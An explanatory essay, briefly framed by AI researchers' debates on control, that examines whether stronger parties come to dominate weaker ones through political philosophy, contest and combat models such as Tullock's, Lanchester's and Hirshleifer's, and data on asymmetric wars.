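# Does the stronger party come to dominate the weaker, and can the weaker stay in control?

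## What is being claimed?

Two claims about power and control recur in long-standing debates among political thinkers, historians, economists and biologists, and more recently among artificial intelligence researchers. The first is that whichever party commands more force, energy or computation tends to dominate the other. The second is that when a party controls a much stronger one, control eventually passes to the stronger. These are separate arguments with different premises, but people often assert them together, as though the second were the first with more time allowed. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones can be read either way. Keeping the two claims apart requires a few terms.

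### The terms

Power is the capacity to bring about outcomes against resistance. A parent who carries a protesting child out of a playground has power in this sense. The definition is close to that of the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on.

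To control resources is to actually decide what is done with them, regardless of who would win a fight over them. The treasurer of a tennis club controls its bank account even if the members could overpower her. Weber defined a related concept, *Herrschaft* or "imperative control", as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. He distinguished it from power because almost any quality or circumstance may let a person get his way once, whereas a lasting relation of command requires at least some willingness to obey.

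Dominance is a lasting ability to set the terms on which the other party lives. The only employer in a remote mining town dominates the workforce when it fixes wages and rents year after year. A customer who wins an argument over a bill does not dominate the shop.

A weaker controller is a party that directs another party which could defeat it in an open conflict, such as the frail owner of a removals firm who tells six young men what to lift. Mismatch is the difference between a party's share of power and its share of control or benefits. Suppose the singer in a four-person band draws most of the audience and could impose her wishes by threatening to leave, but takes a quarter of the fee like everyone else. The mismatch is large, but by this definition it may or may not last.

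### Which party is the stronger one?

Force is the ability to push, hold or injure. Energy is the supply of food, fuel or current that a party can use. Computation is the processing of information, and with it the ability to foresee, plan and coordinate. Each can increase the others. In modern terms, the English political writer James Harrington traced force back to energy in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656). He answered those who traced all government to the sword by saying that a sword without a hand is only cold iron. He argued that the hand is an army, that an army is "a beast that has a great belly, and must be fed", and that command of the army therefore goes to whoever owns the land that feeds it.

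Which party is stronger can also depend on which of the three kinds of strength is compared. A riding horse weighs several times as much as its rider and could throw or trample him. The horse is stronger in force and energy, so by those measures the rider is a weaker party in control, and the pair is a counterexample to the claim that the stronger party dominates. The rider is stronger in computation, and by that measure the pair seems to confirm the claim.

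Which party is stronger also depends on who and what we count as part of each. A horse would win a fight with one unaided person, but horses would not win a war against people with fences and rifles.

If an observer waits to see which party came to dominate and then picks a measure of power on which that party was ahead, the first claim becomes true by definition, and no historical case could count against it. To test the claim, the observer has to choose the measure of power and decide who belongs to each side before looking at the outcome.

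### The first claim: the stronger party comes to dominate

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. When two parties want incompatible things and neither gives way, a contest, or the threat of one, settles the matter.
2. The party with more power is the likelier winner, and the wider the gap the likelier its victory.
3. A party that has won, and would win again, can set the loser's terms for as long as the gap remains.
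4. Therefore the more powerful party tends to come to dominate.

The most famous statement of the claim that the strong dominate the weak comes from the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC Athens sent thirty-eight ships and more than three thousand soldiers against Melos, a small island that wished to stay neutral. In *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides has the Athenian envoys tell the islanders that arguments about right count only between evenly matched sides, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The envoys call it a law of nature that gods and men rule wherever they can. The Melians answer that the fortune of war is sometimes more even than the numbers, and that Sparta will come to help. Sparta did not come, and although the islanders twice seized part of the besiegers' lines, the Athenians tightened the siege, someone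 inside turned traitor, and the town surrendered. Thucydides composed the speeches himself, so they show how a Greek of the time put the argument but do not prove the envoys' law.

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), gave the classic reason to doubt that the stronger party's advantage is safe. Among human beings, he wrote, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by banding together with others in the same danger. But he was writing about killing, which is a much lesser feat than ruling. His argument also assumes that people are roughly equal in body and mind, so it doesn't apply where the gap is much wider than any between two people. In the same chapter, Hobbes argues that fear can drive a strong party to dominate neighbours it might otherwise leave alone. He says a man who cannot trust others does best to master as many of them as he can, until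 he sees no power left that could endanger him.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume considered what happens when the rough equality fails. In *Of Justice*, he imagined creatures living among us who can reason but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought our relations with them would not amount to society. There would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other", and only our compassion would restrain us. He took this to be our actual situation with animals.

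Hobbes and Hume do not contradict each other here, because they describe gaps of different sizes. But Hume cautioned that the size of a gap can be misjudged. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine that the gap between themselves and the native peoples of America was like the one he described, and threw off all restraint in treating them. He also wrote that men, when united, have the bodily force to keep women in something like slavery, but that they commonly fail to stay united.

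The step from winning to dominating needs more care than it usually gets, because "prevailing" covers at least five different outcomes:

- Winning is coming out ahead in one contest.
- Ruling is issuing commands that the other side goes on obeying.
- Extracting is taking a payment while leaving the other side to run its own affairs.
- Displacing is occupying the place or the resources that the other side had.
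- Destroying is ending the other side's existence as a party.

The Athenians first proposed extraction, in which the Melians would keep their country and pay tribute as allies. When the Melians refused, the Athenians defeated them, killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent five hundred colonists to live on the island. Athens never ruled the Melians. Eleven years later it lost its fleet, and the Spartan commander Lysander gathered the Melians he could find and gave them their island back.

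Extraction does not require greater strength. Harrington observed that the King of Denmark, who was not among the most powerful princes, could take a toll from the greatest of them because he controlled the strait into the Baltic.

Niccolò Machiavelli, in *The Prince*, treated the choice among these outcomes as a practical problem. A conqueror who wants to hold a city used to freedom can ruin it, live there, or leave it its own laws while drawing tribute and setting up a friendly oligarchy. Sparta set up oligarchies in Athens and Thebes but lost both cities, while Rome kept Capua, Carthage and Numantia by dismantling them. Pisa rebelled in the name of its old liberty even after a hundred years under Florence. Machiavelli concluded that the safe courses are to ruin the city or to live there. Victory therefore doesn't always mean dominance, because a party that has destroyed its rival has nobody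 left to dominate.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the strongest party is "never strong enough to be always the master" unless it turns strength into right and obedience into duty. If force created right, any greater force would take over that right. A traveller hands his purse to a brigand with a pistol out of prudence, and owes him nothing once the pistol is gone. A man who enslaved half the world one person at a time would still have only a collection of separate subjects, who would scatter at his death. Rousseau's main concern was legitimacy, and he asserted more than he showed that rule without it fails in practice. Weber offered some support, generalising from experience that rule based on material interest alone is relatively unstable and that rulers normally cultivate a belief in their right to command. But he allowed that a ruler can drop even the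 pretence of legitimacy towards his subjects when they are helpless and his guards share his interests, though the basis of his hold on the guards still matters.

### The second claim: a weaker controller cannot last

This argument starts from a situation in which the weaker side already has control.

1. A weaker controller directs a party that could defeat it in an open conflict.
2. The stronger party has, or will at some time acquire, aims that it could serve better by taking control itself.
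3. While that remains so, there is some chance each year that it takes control, and this chance does not dwindle away.
4. Once the stronger party has control, the weaker does not get it back.
5. Therefore control eventually passes to the stronger party and stays there.

The first claim can be true while this one is false. Imagine a palace guard that would beat its king in any fight. If the guardsmen don't want the throne, or if none of them will act without being sure the others will too, no contest occurs and the king may reign safely. Because the first claim covers only who wins and dominates when parties fight or threaten to, the second needs a further premise, that a fight, or a quiet surrender to avoid one, must come.

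The king and his guard resemble an example in Hume's *Of the First Principles of Government*, where a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like beasts but had to lead his praetorian guards like men. Hume found nothing more surprising than how easily the few govern the many. Force is always on the side of the governed, he reasoned, so the governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant the belief that the government is useful, together with beliefs about who has a right to power and to property. He argued that fear alone is not enough, because a tyrant can do little by his own strength and the rest of his power consists in other people's readiness to obey him.

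A fair objection to the general statement is that the force of the governed is only the sum of their individual strengths, and millions of people who cannot act together are hardly a stronger party. The objection is much weaker in the case of the guards, who were armed, organised and close at hand.

Harrington had already argued for something like the second claim, using land as his measure of power. If one man owns about three quarters of a territory, its natural government is absolute monarchy; if a nobility does, a mixed monarchy; if the land is spread widely, a commonwealth. A government that relies on force to resist this balance is "violent" and "of short continuance", because the balance will destroy whatever opposes it unless someone destroys the balance first. Hume thought that basing government on property went too far. He replied that a government may endure for "several ages"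 even though power and property do not coincide. This happens chiefly where the original constitution gives a propertied order no share in power, so its members have no pretext for claiming any. If they have a small share, they will expand it, as the House of Commons did in England. Neither man supported his view by counting cases. If Hume is right, such a government can last a long time, but it may still fall eventually.

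### Two meanings of "unstable"

In one sense, an arrangement is unstable if a small disturbance grows, as with a pencil balanced on its point or Hume's constitution in which a small share of power becomes a large one. In the other sense, an arrangement is unstable if it has some chance of ending each year. A glass on a shelf in earthquake country stays put if nudged an inch, but in any year an earthquake may knock it to the floor.

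Neither kind of instability implies the other. A bicycle topples if left alone, but a rider who keeps correcting it can stay upright. Similarly, a weaker controller may stay in control even when mismatch tends to grow, if it can keep correcting the mismatch. Nor does a century without trouble prove that an arrangement is safe.

"Eventually" depends on the yearly sense. An arrangement's hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that it ends in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. If *h* is constant, the chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. At one per cent a year, an arrangement has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a millennium. At a tenth of a per cent, its chance of surviving a century is about 90 per cent. If the hazard rate is constant and above zero, however small, the chance of lasting for ever is zero.

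A falling hazard need not make the end of an arrangement certain. Suppose the hazard is one per cent a year for the first ten years and halves every decade after that. The chance of lasting for ever is then about 82 per cent. In general, the end is certain only if the sum of the yearly hazards over all future years grows without limit. The second claim therefore depends on the premise that the hazard does not fall fast enough to keep that sum finite. No finite stretch of history can settle that premise outright, but a historical record can provide an estimate of the hazard and some indication of whether it falls as an arrangement ages.

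A constant hazard of losing power eventually ends the rule of the strong too, so the fact that weaker controllers have lost power proves little until we compare their hazard with that of rulers who were stronger than their subjects. The argument also depends heavily on the premise that control never returns. If each year control has a 1% chance of passing to the stronger side and a 3% chance of coming back, the weaker side will still be in charge three quarters of the time in the long run.

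## When does a resource advantage decide a contest?

The argument that the strong come to dominate rests on the premise that the party with more power is more likely to win a contest. The premise holds whether a party with twice its rival's resources wins 51 contests in a hundred, 67, or all of them, but how much more likely it is to win matters a great deal. Economists who study conflict model this with a contest success function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from the resources both sides commit.

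### From resources to a chance of winning

The best-known contest success function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who was studying how interest groups compete for government favours. If the two sides commit resources *F*₁ and *F*₂, the first side's chance of winning is

*p*₁ = *F*₁^*m* / (*F*₁^*m* + *F*₂^*m*)

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly it rewards a resource advantage. Two sides that commit equal amounts have an even chance whatever *m* is. Otherwise the better-resourced side's chance of winning depends heavily on it:

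| Resource advantage | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99% |

When *m* is 0.5, a side with ten times its rival's resources loses about one contest in four. To be 99 per cent sure of winning, a side needs about 10 times its rival's resources when *m* is 2, 99 times when *m* is 1, and nearly 10,000 times when *m* is 0.5.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer examined this formula in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989). He noted that *p*₁ can also stand for a share of the prize, such as a part of a disputed territory. He thought the formula suited an idealised battlefield with no hiding places, where both sides have full information and their weapons never flag. It has an awkward implication, which is that a side committing nothing loses everything, even to a single enemy soldier. For conflicts with refuges, poor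 information and tired victors, Hirshleifer proposed a formula based on the difference between the two commitments:

*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*F*₂ − *F*₁)))

Here *k* takes the place of *m*. Under this formula, 20 against 10 gives the same chance as 110 against 100, whereas Tullock's formula treats the first as a big advantage and the second as a small one. (The Elo ratings that rank chess players use the same curve.)

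The choice of formula affects whether the sides fight at all. Under Tullock's formula, two disarmed sides can't stay disarmed, because whichever arms first takes the whole prize with even a tiny force. Under the difference formula, they can. Hirshleifer calculated that with *k* = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, neither gains by arming alone, so they share the prize in peace. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the side that values it more commits about 66, while the other commits nothing and keeps about 7 per cent of the prize. Both sides could raise forces equally easily. One gave way because it had less to gain, but an observer who saw only the outcome might wrongly take it for the weaker party.

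Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what we count as one contest. At *m* = 1, a side with a 2 to 1 advantage wins each battle two times in three. If a war consists of eleven such battles, each independent of the others, that side wins a majority of them about 88 per cent of the time. A modest advantage in each battle can therefore decide the war, unless the weaker side can win the war by winning a single battle.

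### Lanchester's laws

A contest success function takes decisiveness as given, but the English engineer Frederick Lanchester tried to derive the effect of numbers from the way people fight. He published his equations during the First World War for use in aerial combat, and also applied them to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar. In his model the side with the greater fighting strength always wins, which Hirshleifer described as the limit of Tullock's formula as *m* goes to infinity. The open question is how fighting strength depends on numbers.

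MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Suppose *R* red soldiers face *G* green ones, and every soldier can aim at any enemy. Each red soldier puts *r* greens out of action per hour, and each green soldier puts *g* reds out of action. The two sides then shrink at the rates

*dR*/*dt* = −*gG* and *dG*/*dt* = −*rR*

Dividing one equation by the other and rearranging gives *rR dR* = *gG dG*. Integrating this shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant throughout the battle. This result is the square law, under which an army's fighting strength is the effectiveness of its soldiers multiplied by the square of their number.

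If 200 soldiers fight 100 of equal skill, the constant is 200² − 100² = 30,000. When the smaller side has nobody left, the larger still has √30,000, or about 173 soldiers, and has lost only about 27. This happens because the larger side starts with twice as many shooters, so at first it inflicts losses twice as fast as it suffers them. Its enemy also has only half as many soldiers to lose, so the ratio of the larger side to the smaller grows as the battle goes on.

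Lanchester thought that ancient hand-to-hand combat worked differently. If soldiers fight in pairs, the extra men on the larger side have to wait their turn. If the fighters are equally good, both sides then lose the same number on average, so 200 against 100 leaves about 100 survivors. The same result holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, because each side's loss rate is then proportional to the number of enemies shooting times the number of its own soldiers who can be hit. This product, *RG*, is the same for both sides and cancels when we divide one rate by the other, which gives the linear law, in which *rR* − *gG* stays constant.

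The two laws differ in how much skill can make up for numbers. A side outnumbered ten to one can match its opponent under the linear law if each of its soldiers is ten times as effective, but under the square law each has to be a hundred times as effective. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that a small increase in numbers easily makes up for a lack of skill under the square law, but not under the linear law.

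Tactics can overcome an advantage in numbers by keeping the larger army from fighting all at once. In an example of MacKay's, 200 reds face 100 greens, who are three times as effective. If they all fight at once, the reds win with 100 left. If the greens can catch the reds in two separate groups of 100, the greens win both fights and have about 58 soldiers left. MacKay cites Hannibal at Cannae as a commander who stopped a larger army from using all its men at once.

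MacKay also describes a case where the square law fails even though everyone can aim. A small force with much better weapons faces a huge crowd of enemies. The small force finds targets easily, but most of its enemies cannot use their weapons against it. The early stages of the fight therefore follow something like the linear law, and the small force can win them even though the square law predicts its defeat.

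### Tests on battles and ants

Researchers have tested the laws mainly on Kursk, the Ardennes and Iwo Jima, three Second World War battles for which daily figures exist. They usually measure the fit by R², the proportion of the variation in daily losses that a model accounts for. A model scores 1 if it fits perfectly and 0 if it does no better than predicting the average loss every day.

Studies of the Ardennes data disagree. Bracken's *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (1995) found that the linear law fitted. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from the entire campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Lucas and Turkes's *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004) explained that such studies disagree because many versions of the equations fit the data about equally well,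 so small differences in method decide which one fits best. It also found that none of the basic laws fitted either battle particularly well.

*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) collects R² scores for attempts to fit Lanchester's laws to battle data. For Kursk, the Lucas and Turkes models reached only about 0.1. Another analysis counted only the troops fighting each day, which raised the score to 0.62 for the linear law and 0.29 for the square law. When that analysis split the battle into four phases, according to whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, defending or withdrawing, every law scored about 0.8. But so did a model that ignored troop numbers and predicted the average losses of each phase. Once the type of fighting was known, the size of the armies added little to the fit.

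Pincombe and colleagues then looked at the Kursk data themselves and found a pattern that contradicts the square law. On days when the Soviets had more men relative to the Germans, they also lost more men relative to the Germans. One possible explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier fighting, though the researchers doubted that this explained the whole pattern. They also found that Soviet losses closely followed the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans used, multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers. Lanchester's equations assume that more soldiers means more shooting, but for most of the battle the amount of ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to how many German soldiers there were.

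The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on the institute's own data sets, none of which could establish the square law. The evidence from Iwo Jima is more favourable to the law. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) compares the square law with a newer model and finds that it does worse than guessing the average at Kursk, but about as well as the newer model in one of three Iwo Jima scenarios. MacKay thinks the poor record is unsurprising because the model describes constant, tactically blind slaughter, and nobody collects accurate daily figures in those conditions. Where good figures exist, they usually cover a string of small engagements.

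Biologists have tested the laws on animals, whose battles they can stage. When researchers set groups of fire ants against each other in different ratios and counted the dead, a group's strength rose roughly in proportion to its numbers, as the linear law predicts if ants mostly fight one on one. The losses did not fit the square law, which had seemed a promising explanation for why some ants rely on huge numbers of small workers. Work on chimpanzees gave the square law more support.

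These are tests of how losses build up during a battle. The larger army could still win most battles even if all of Lanchester's equations were wrong, and only a count of wars and battles can show whether it does. But the tests undermine the idea that the value of numbers rises steeply, and by a fixed rule, in all fighting.

### The paradox of power

So far the resources each side commits to the fight have been fixed. In practice each side decides how much to commit, and it can't use the same resources for both fighting and producing. Hirshleifer argued in *The Paradox of Power* (1991) that this choice often favours the poorer side.

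Heley (2022), in an implementation also called *The Paradox of Power*, gives the equations. Each side divides its resources *R* between productive effort *E* and fighting effort *F*. In the simplest case, everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, *I* = *E*₁ + *E*₂. They fight over the pool, and Tullock's formula gives their shares. Each side picks the *F* that maximizes its income, taking the other's choice as fixed.

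Suppose one side has 120, the other has 80, and *m* = 1. An extra unit of fighting raises a side's share of the whole pool. It also shrinks the pool by one unit, of which the side would have received only its share. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives each side's best choice:

*F*₁ = *m p*₂ *I* and *F*₂ = *m p*₁ *I*

Dividing the first by the second gives *F*₁/*F*₂ = *p*₂/*p*₁. By Tullock's formula, *p*₂/*p*₁ = (*F*₂/*F*₁)^*m*, so *F*₁/*F*₂ = (*F*₂/*F*₁)^*m*, which holds only if *F*₁ = *F*₂. Both sides therefore spend the same amount on fighting and get half the pool each. With these numbers, each spends 50 on fighting, the richer side produces 70 and the poorer 30, and each receives an income of 50.

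The poorer side has spent 62 per cent of its resources on fighting, against 42 per cent for the richer. It fights harder because the other side produces most of what they are fighting over. The richer side could easily spend more than 50, but every extra unit would come out of a pool that it already mostly supplies. The fighting also hurts both sides by reducing the pool from 200 to 100.

This equality holds only if the poorer side has enough resources to match what its rival puts into fighting. At *m* = 1, it does as long as the richer side has no more than three times its resources. When one side has 180 and the other 20, the poorer side puts all 20 into fighting and would put in more if it could. The richer side's best reply is to put in about 43. The poorer side, which started with a tenth of the resources, then gets 20/63, or about 32 per cent, of an income pool of 137.

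Higher decisiveness changes the result. With the same 180 and 20 but *m* = 3, the richer side spends about 42, slightly less than before but still just over twice the poorer side's 20. Cubing that ratio gives the richer side an advantage of about nine to one, so the poorer side's share falls to about 10 per cent, the same as its share of the resources. If *m* is any higher, the richer side ends up with more than its share of the resources. Hirshleifer concluded that, in general, the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough.

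The paradox is also weaker when the two sides' work is complementary, so that each side's effort produces more when combined with the other's. In Heley's equations, the number *s* represents this complementarity and equals 1 in the simple case above. If *s* is 2, the side with 80 has more reason to keep producing, because its scarce effort now adds more to the pool. It puts about 45 into fighting while the richer side puts in 53, and its share drops from half to 46 per cent, which is still more than its 40 per cent of the resources.

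Hirshleifer used the paradox to explain why democracies and other political systems often redistribute income from the rich to the poor. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith tested it in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for it (*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, 1998).

The paradox is evidence against a simple version of the first claim, in which greater resources lead directly to greater control over what both sides produce. But it depends on the poorer side being able to fight for everything the richer side produces, so it does not cover a rich party that can keep its output out of reach. The model also resets each side's resources to their starting level every round, so the richer side cannot use a victory to weaken its rival for the next round.

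### When anarchy lasts and when one side takes over

Hirshleifer dropped that last restriction in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), where the sides fight over the resource base itself, such as land, and a side that wins more of it can support a larger force. He used "anarchy" to mean a situation in which each party can seize and defend resources and no higher authority stops it. His examples in a later version of the article, published as a book chapter (2009), include struggles between states, gang warfare in Chicago under prohibition, claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and animals that hold territories.

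In a simplified version, both sides always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting and divide the land after each round according to Tullock's formula. The outcome then depends on decisiveness, *m*. Suppose one side starts with twice as much land. If *m* is 0.5, its advantage falls to 1.41 to 1 after the first round, then 1.19, then 1.09, so the sides move towards equality. If *m* is 1, the ratio stays at 2 to 1. If *m* is 2, the advantage grows to 4 to 1, then 16, then 256, which leaves the smaller side with less than 1% of the land after three rounds.

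Hirshleifer's first condition for anarchy to last is therefore that decisiveness stays low enough. His second is that fighting leaves each side with enough income to survive. A side that can defend its land only by spending almost everything on soldiers may starve even though it has lost nothing in battle. When either condition fails, anarchy breaks down and may give way to rule by the stronger side.

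The first condition assumes that each side is a single decision-maker. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) instead modeled each side as a group whose members decide separately how hard to fight. He found the opposite result, that fighting and production could continue side by side even when decisiveness was well above 1. Members would rather let others in their group do the fighting, which limits escalation. But Hausken also found that high decisiveness makes the balance easier to upset.

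Other models of repeated conflict give different results. In *Continuing Conflict*, two groups fight indefinitely over a renewable natural resource, and the paradox of power corrects itself over time. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models families that inherit power, invest in more of it, and compete for resources in every generation. It uses Hirshleifer's difference formula, under which an extra unit of power helps most when the competitors are evenly matched. A family that falls far behind gains little from trying to catch up, so it tries less and falls further behind. Small societies can settle into equality, oligarchy or dictatorship, depending on where they start, but in large enough societies power always ends up with a few.

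Weak parties give up in Papazyan's model but fight harder in Hirshleifer's 1991 model. Both responses are rational, because a poor side in Hirshleifer's model can improve its income with every soldier it adds, while a family far behind its competitors in Papazyan's gets almost nothing for its next unit of power.

*Ruling the Roost* (2024) suggests that the rules of a contest can matter as much as the players' starting positions. In its experiment, six players repeatedly competed for prizes called chickens. When the rules allowed patronage, the top player won almost half of the chickens and the bottom player 2 per cent. Without patronage, the shares were 20 and 13 per cent, and winning a chicken made a player less likely to win later ones. Inequality under patronage was milder than the theory predicted.

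### The jungle

In all of these models a weaker party has some chance of resisting, but in *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) it has none. The jungle contains people and a fixed stock of goods. People are strictly ranked by strength, everyone knows the ranking, and a stronger person can take anything from a weaker one at no cost. An equilibrium is a distribution of goods in which nobody wants to take anything he is able to take.

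In the simplest example, there are as many houses as people, and each person can live in only one. The strongest person takes the house he likes best, the second strongest takes his favourite of those left, and so on down to the weakest, who gets the last house. No other distribution is stable, because someone could seize a house he preferred. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, under standard assumptions, there is also exactly one equilibrium when goods can be divided.

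They also proved that this equilibrium is efficient, in the economist's sense that nobody can be better off without somebody else being worse off. An efficient distribution can still be miserable for the people at the bottom. Economists often cite efficiency in favour of markets, and drawing that parallel was part of the article's purpose. Rubinstein described the article as a rhetorical exercise about what economics students learn from their textbooks.

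The weak have anything in the jungle only because each person can consume a limited amount. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without this limit the strongest person would take everything. They defend the limit as realistic for basic needs but admit that it is not plausible for wealth, which people also want for status and influence. What the weak keep therefore depends on what the strong want. If the strongest person loves the house that everybody else likes least, some market prices would make him the poorest person in the jungle.

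Production makes things worse for the weaker. Piccione pointed out that there may be several ways to produce everything the strongest person wants. If that person doesn't care about the others, he may choose one that uses up materials they need, even though another would serve him equally well. The others can then lose a great deal without him gaining anything or intending harm.

Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in a new version of *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, present the model as a corrective to economics that treats all activity as voluntary. The model provides very little evidence about whether the strong dominate, because it assumes that they can. It is more useful for working out what follows if they do.

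### What the models leave out

Piccione and Rubinstein say their basic model leaves out where power comes from, what a party gives up to use it, and coalitions. Most of the two-sided models above also leave out coalitions, since two parties have nobody else to join.

Consider three parties with strengths of 5, 4 and 3, where the greater total strength always wins. Any two can defeat the third, but the weaker member of the winning pair would then be alone with a stronger partner, who could eliminate it next. Knowing this, it refuses to join. All three survive, and the strongest never dominates, although it would beat either of the others one-on-one. Acemoglu and Egorov, with Konstantin Sonin, give the general principle that an arrangement is stable when the alternatives that enough of its members would prefer are themselves unstable. Economists often include later conflict between allies in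 their models of alliances. In the framework that Garfinkel and Skaperdas survey, groups first fight each other, and then members of a group fight among themselves.

Hirshleifer's 1991 model also leaves out deterrence. Fighting in the model uses up effort but destroys nothing, so neither side can threaten the other with damage. A weaker side doesn't have to win if it can do more damage than victory is worth. Suppose a prize is worth 100 to the stronger side, which would win it nine times out of ten. A fight then brings in 90 on average. If the weaker side would do 95 worth of damage, the stronger side does better to leave it alone. The contest success function would give the right odds of winning, but the contest would never take place.

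Finally, the models assume that the winner gets the prize as soon as the contest ends. Hirshleifer himself noted in 1989 that a victor generally has to spend resources to find and extract the spoils, even when nobody resists. An army of 200 that beats 100 under the square law has 173 soldiers left. If garrisoning the town they fought over takes 180, the army can win the battle and burn the town, but it has too few soldiers left to rule it.

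## How often have stronger states and armies won?

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft published the best-known count of very unequal wars in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), and extended it to 2003 in a 2005 book of the same title. The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of the 200 wars counted in the book.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

Arreguín-Toft measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He halves the stronger side's figure because a great power has other commitments. He includes the war if the result is at least five times the weaker side's figure, which means an advantage of at least 10 to 1 before halving. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its forces, while North Vietnam had 19 million and 256,000. After halving, the American advantage is about 50 to 1.

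A state can have a ten-to-one advantage on this measure with much smaller advantages in population and soldiers, because the measure multiplies the two. For example, 3.2 times the enemy's population and 3.2 times its soldiers is enough. Similarly, under Lanchester's square law, a threefold advantage in soldiers becomes a ninefold advantage in strength.

The stronger side's record worsened in each half-century:

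| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The last figure represents 21 wins in 43 wars. With so few wars, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 63 per cent. Even 63 per cent is far below the rate for the early nineteenth century, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the decline.

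Part of this trend may come from how the wars were coded, though. In the 2001 article, Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. Counting a stalemate as a loss makes sense if the strong side set out to conquer something. But wars still going on when the count ended nearly always fall in the final period, so counting them as losses makes the strong side's recent record look worse than it may turn out to be.

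When the stronger side loses in this table, it also rarely means that the weaker side came to dominate it. North Vietnam outlasted the United States and took over South Vietnam, but it never controlled the United States. In most of the famous cases, the stronger side failed to impose or keep control abroad. Those failures still count against the claim that the stronger party comes to dominate the weaker. France, for example, left Algeria in 1962 after ruling it for 132 years, even though it still had by far the stronger army.

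The half-century table leaves out the American-led wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which began in 2001 and 2003. *Paths to Victory* (2013), a later study by Christopher Paul and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, covers 71 insurgencies that ended by 2010. The side fighting the insurgents won fewer than half. RAND did not require a ten to one advantage, so its figure doesn't extend Arreguín-Toft's series, but it gives no sign that the strong had recovered their nineteenth-century record. Both stronger and weaker sides have won wars this century. Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021 as American forces were leaving.

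### Why did the strong begin to lose?

In his influential paper *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), Andrew Mack argued that a large gap in power produces a large gap in what the two sides have at stake. The weak side is fighting for its survival, while the strong side would survive a defeat. As the war drags on, the strong side's voters or rival members of its elite therefore lose patience and force it to withdraw. The side that values the prize less gives way, as in Hirshleifer's difference formula.

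Arreguín-Toft replied that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought two small Boer republics from 1899 because it believed it had to control southern Africa to protect the sea route around the Cape, and needed that route to keep its hold on India. He also objected that Mack's argument can't explain why some unequal wars end quickly, or why the strong lose more often than they used to. If a given gap in power always produced the same gap in stakes, the strong should have lost at a roughly constant rate. Mack's defenders could answer that voters have gained more say over wars since 1800, but that would explain the trend by a change in politics rather than by the gap in power.

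Another explanation is that dictatorships fight small wars better than democracies, because they can hide their losses and ignore the laws of war, and that fewer strong states are now dictatorships. Arreguín-Toft doubted this too, because democracies restrict liberties in wartime and dictatorships sometimes loosen their controls.

His own explanation concerns strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking or blocking its army, while an indirect strategy targets its will to fight. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly against civilians. He predicted that the strong side would win when both sides used the same kind of strategy, because nothing would offset its advantage, and that the weak side would win when the strategies differed.

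All four combinations of strategies occurred in Vietnam. American forces nearly always destroyed the North Vietnamese units they met in pitched battles. Guerrillas who avoided such battles did much better. The American bombing of the North, which Arreguín-Toft classes as barbarism, met a conventional air defence and failed to break the North's will. In his theory, the fourth combination, barbarism against guerrillas, favours the strong because guerrillas depend on civilians for food, information and recruits.

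In his 2001 data, the strong won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, while the weak won 63 per cent of those in which they used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7. He attributed the trend to opposite approaches becoming more common after 1945, as the great powers trained for fast tank warfare in Europe while rebels elsewhere copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla campaigns.

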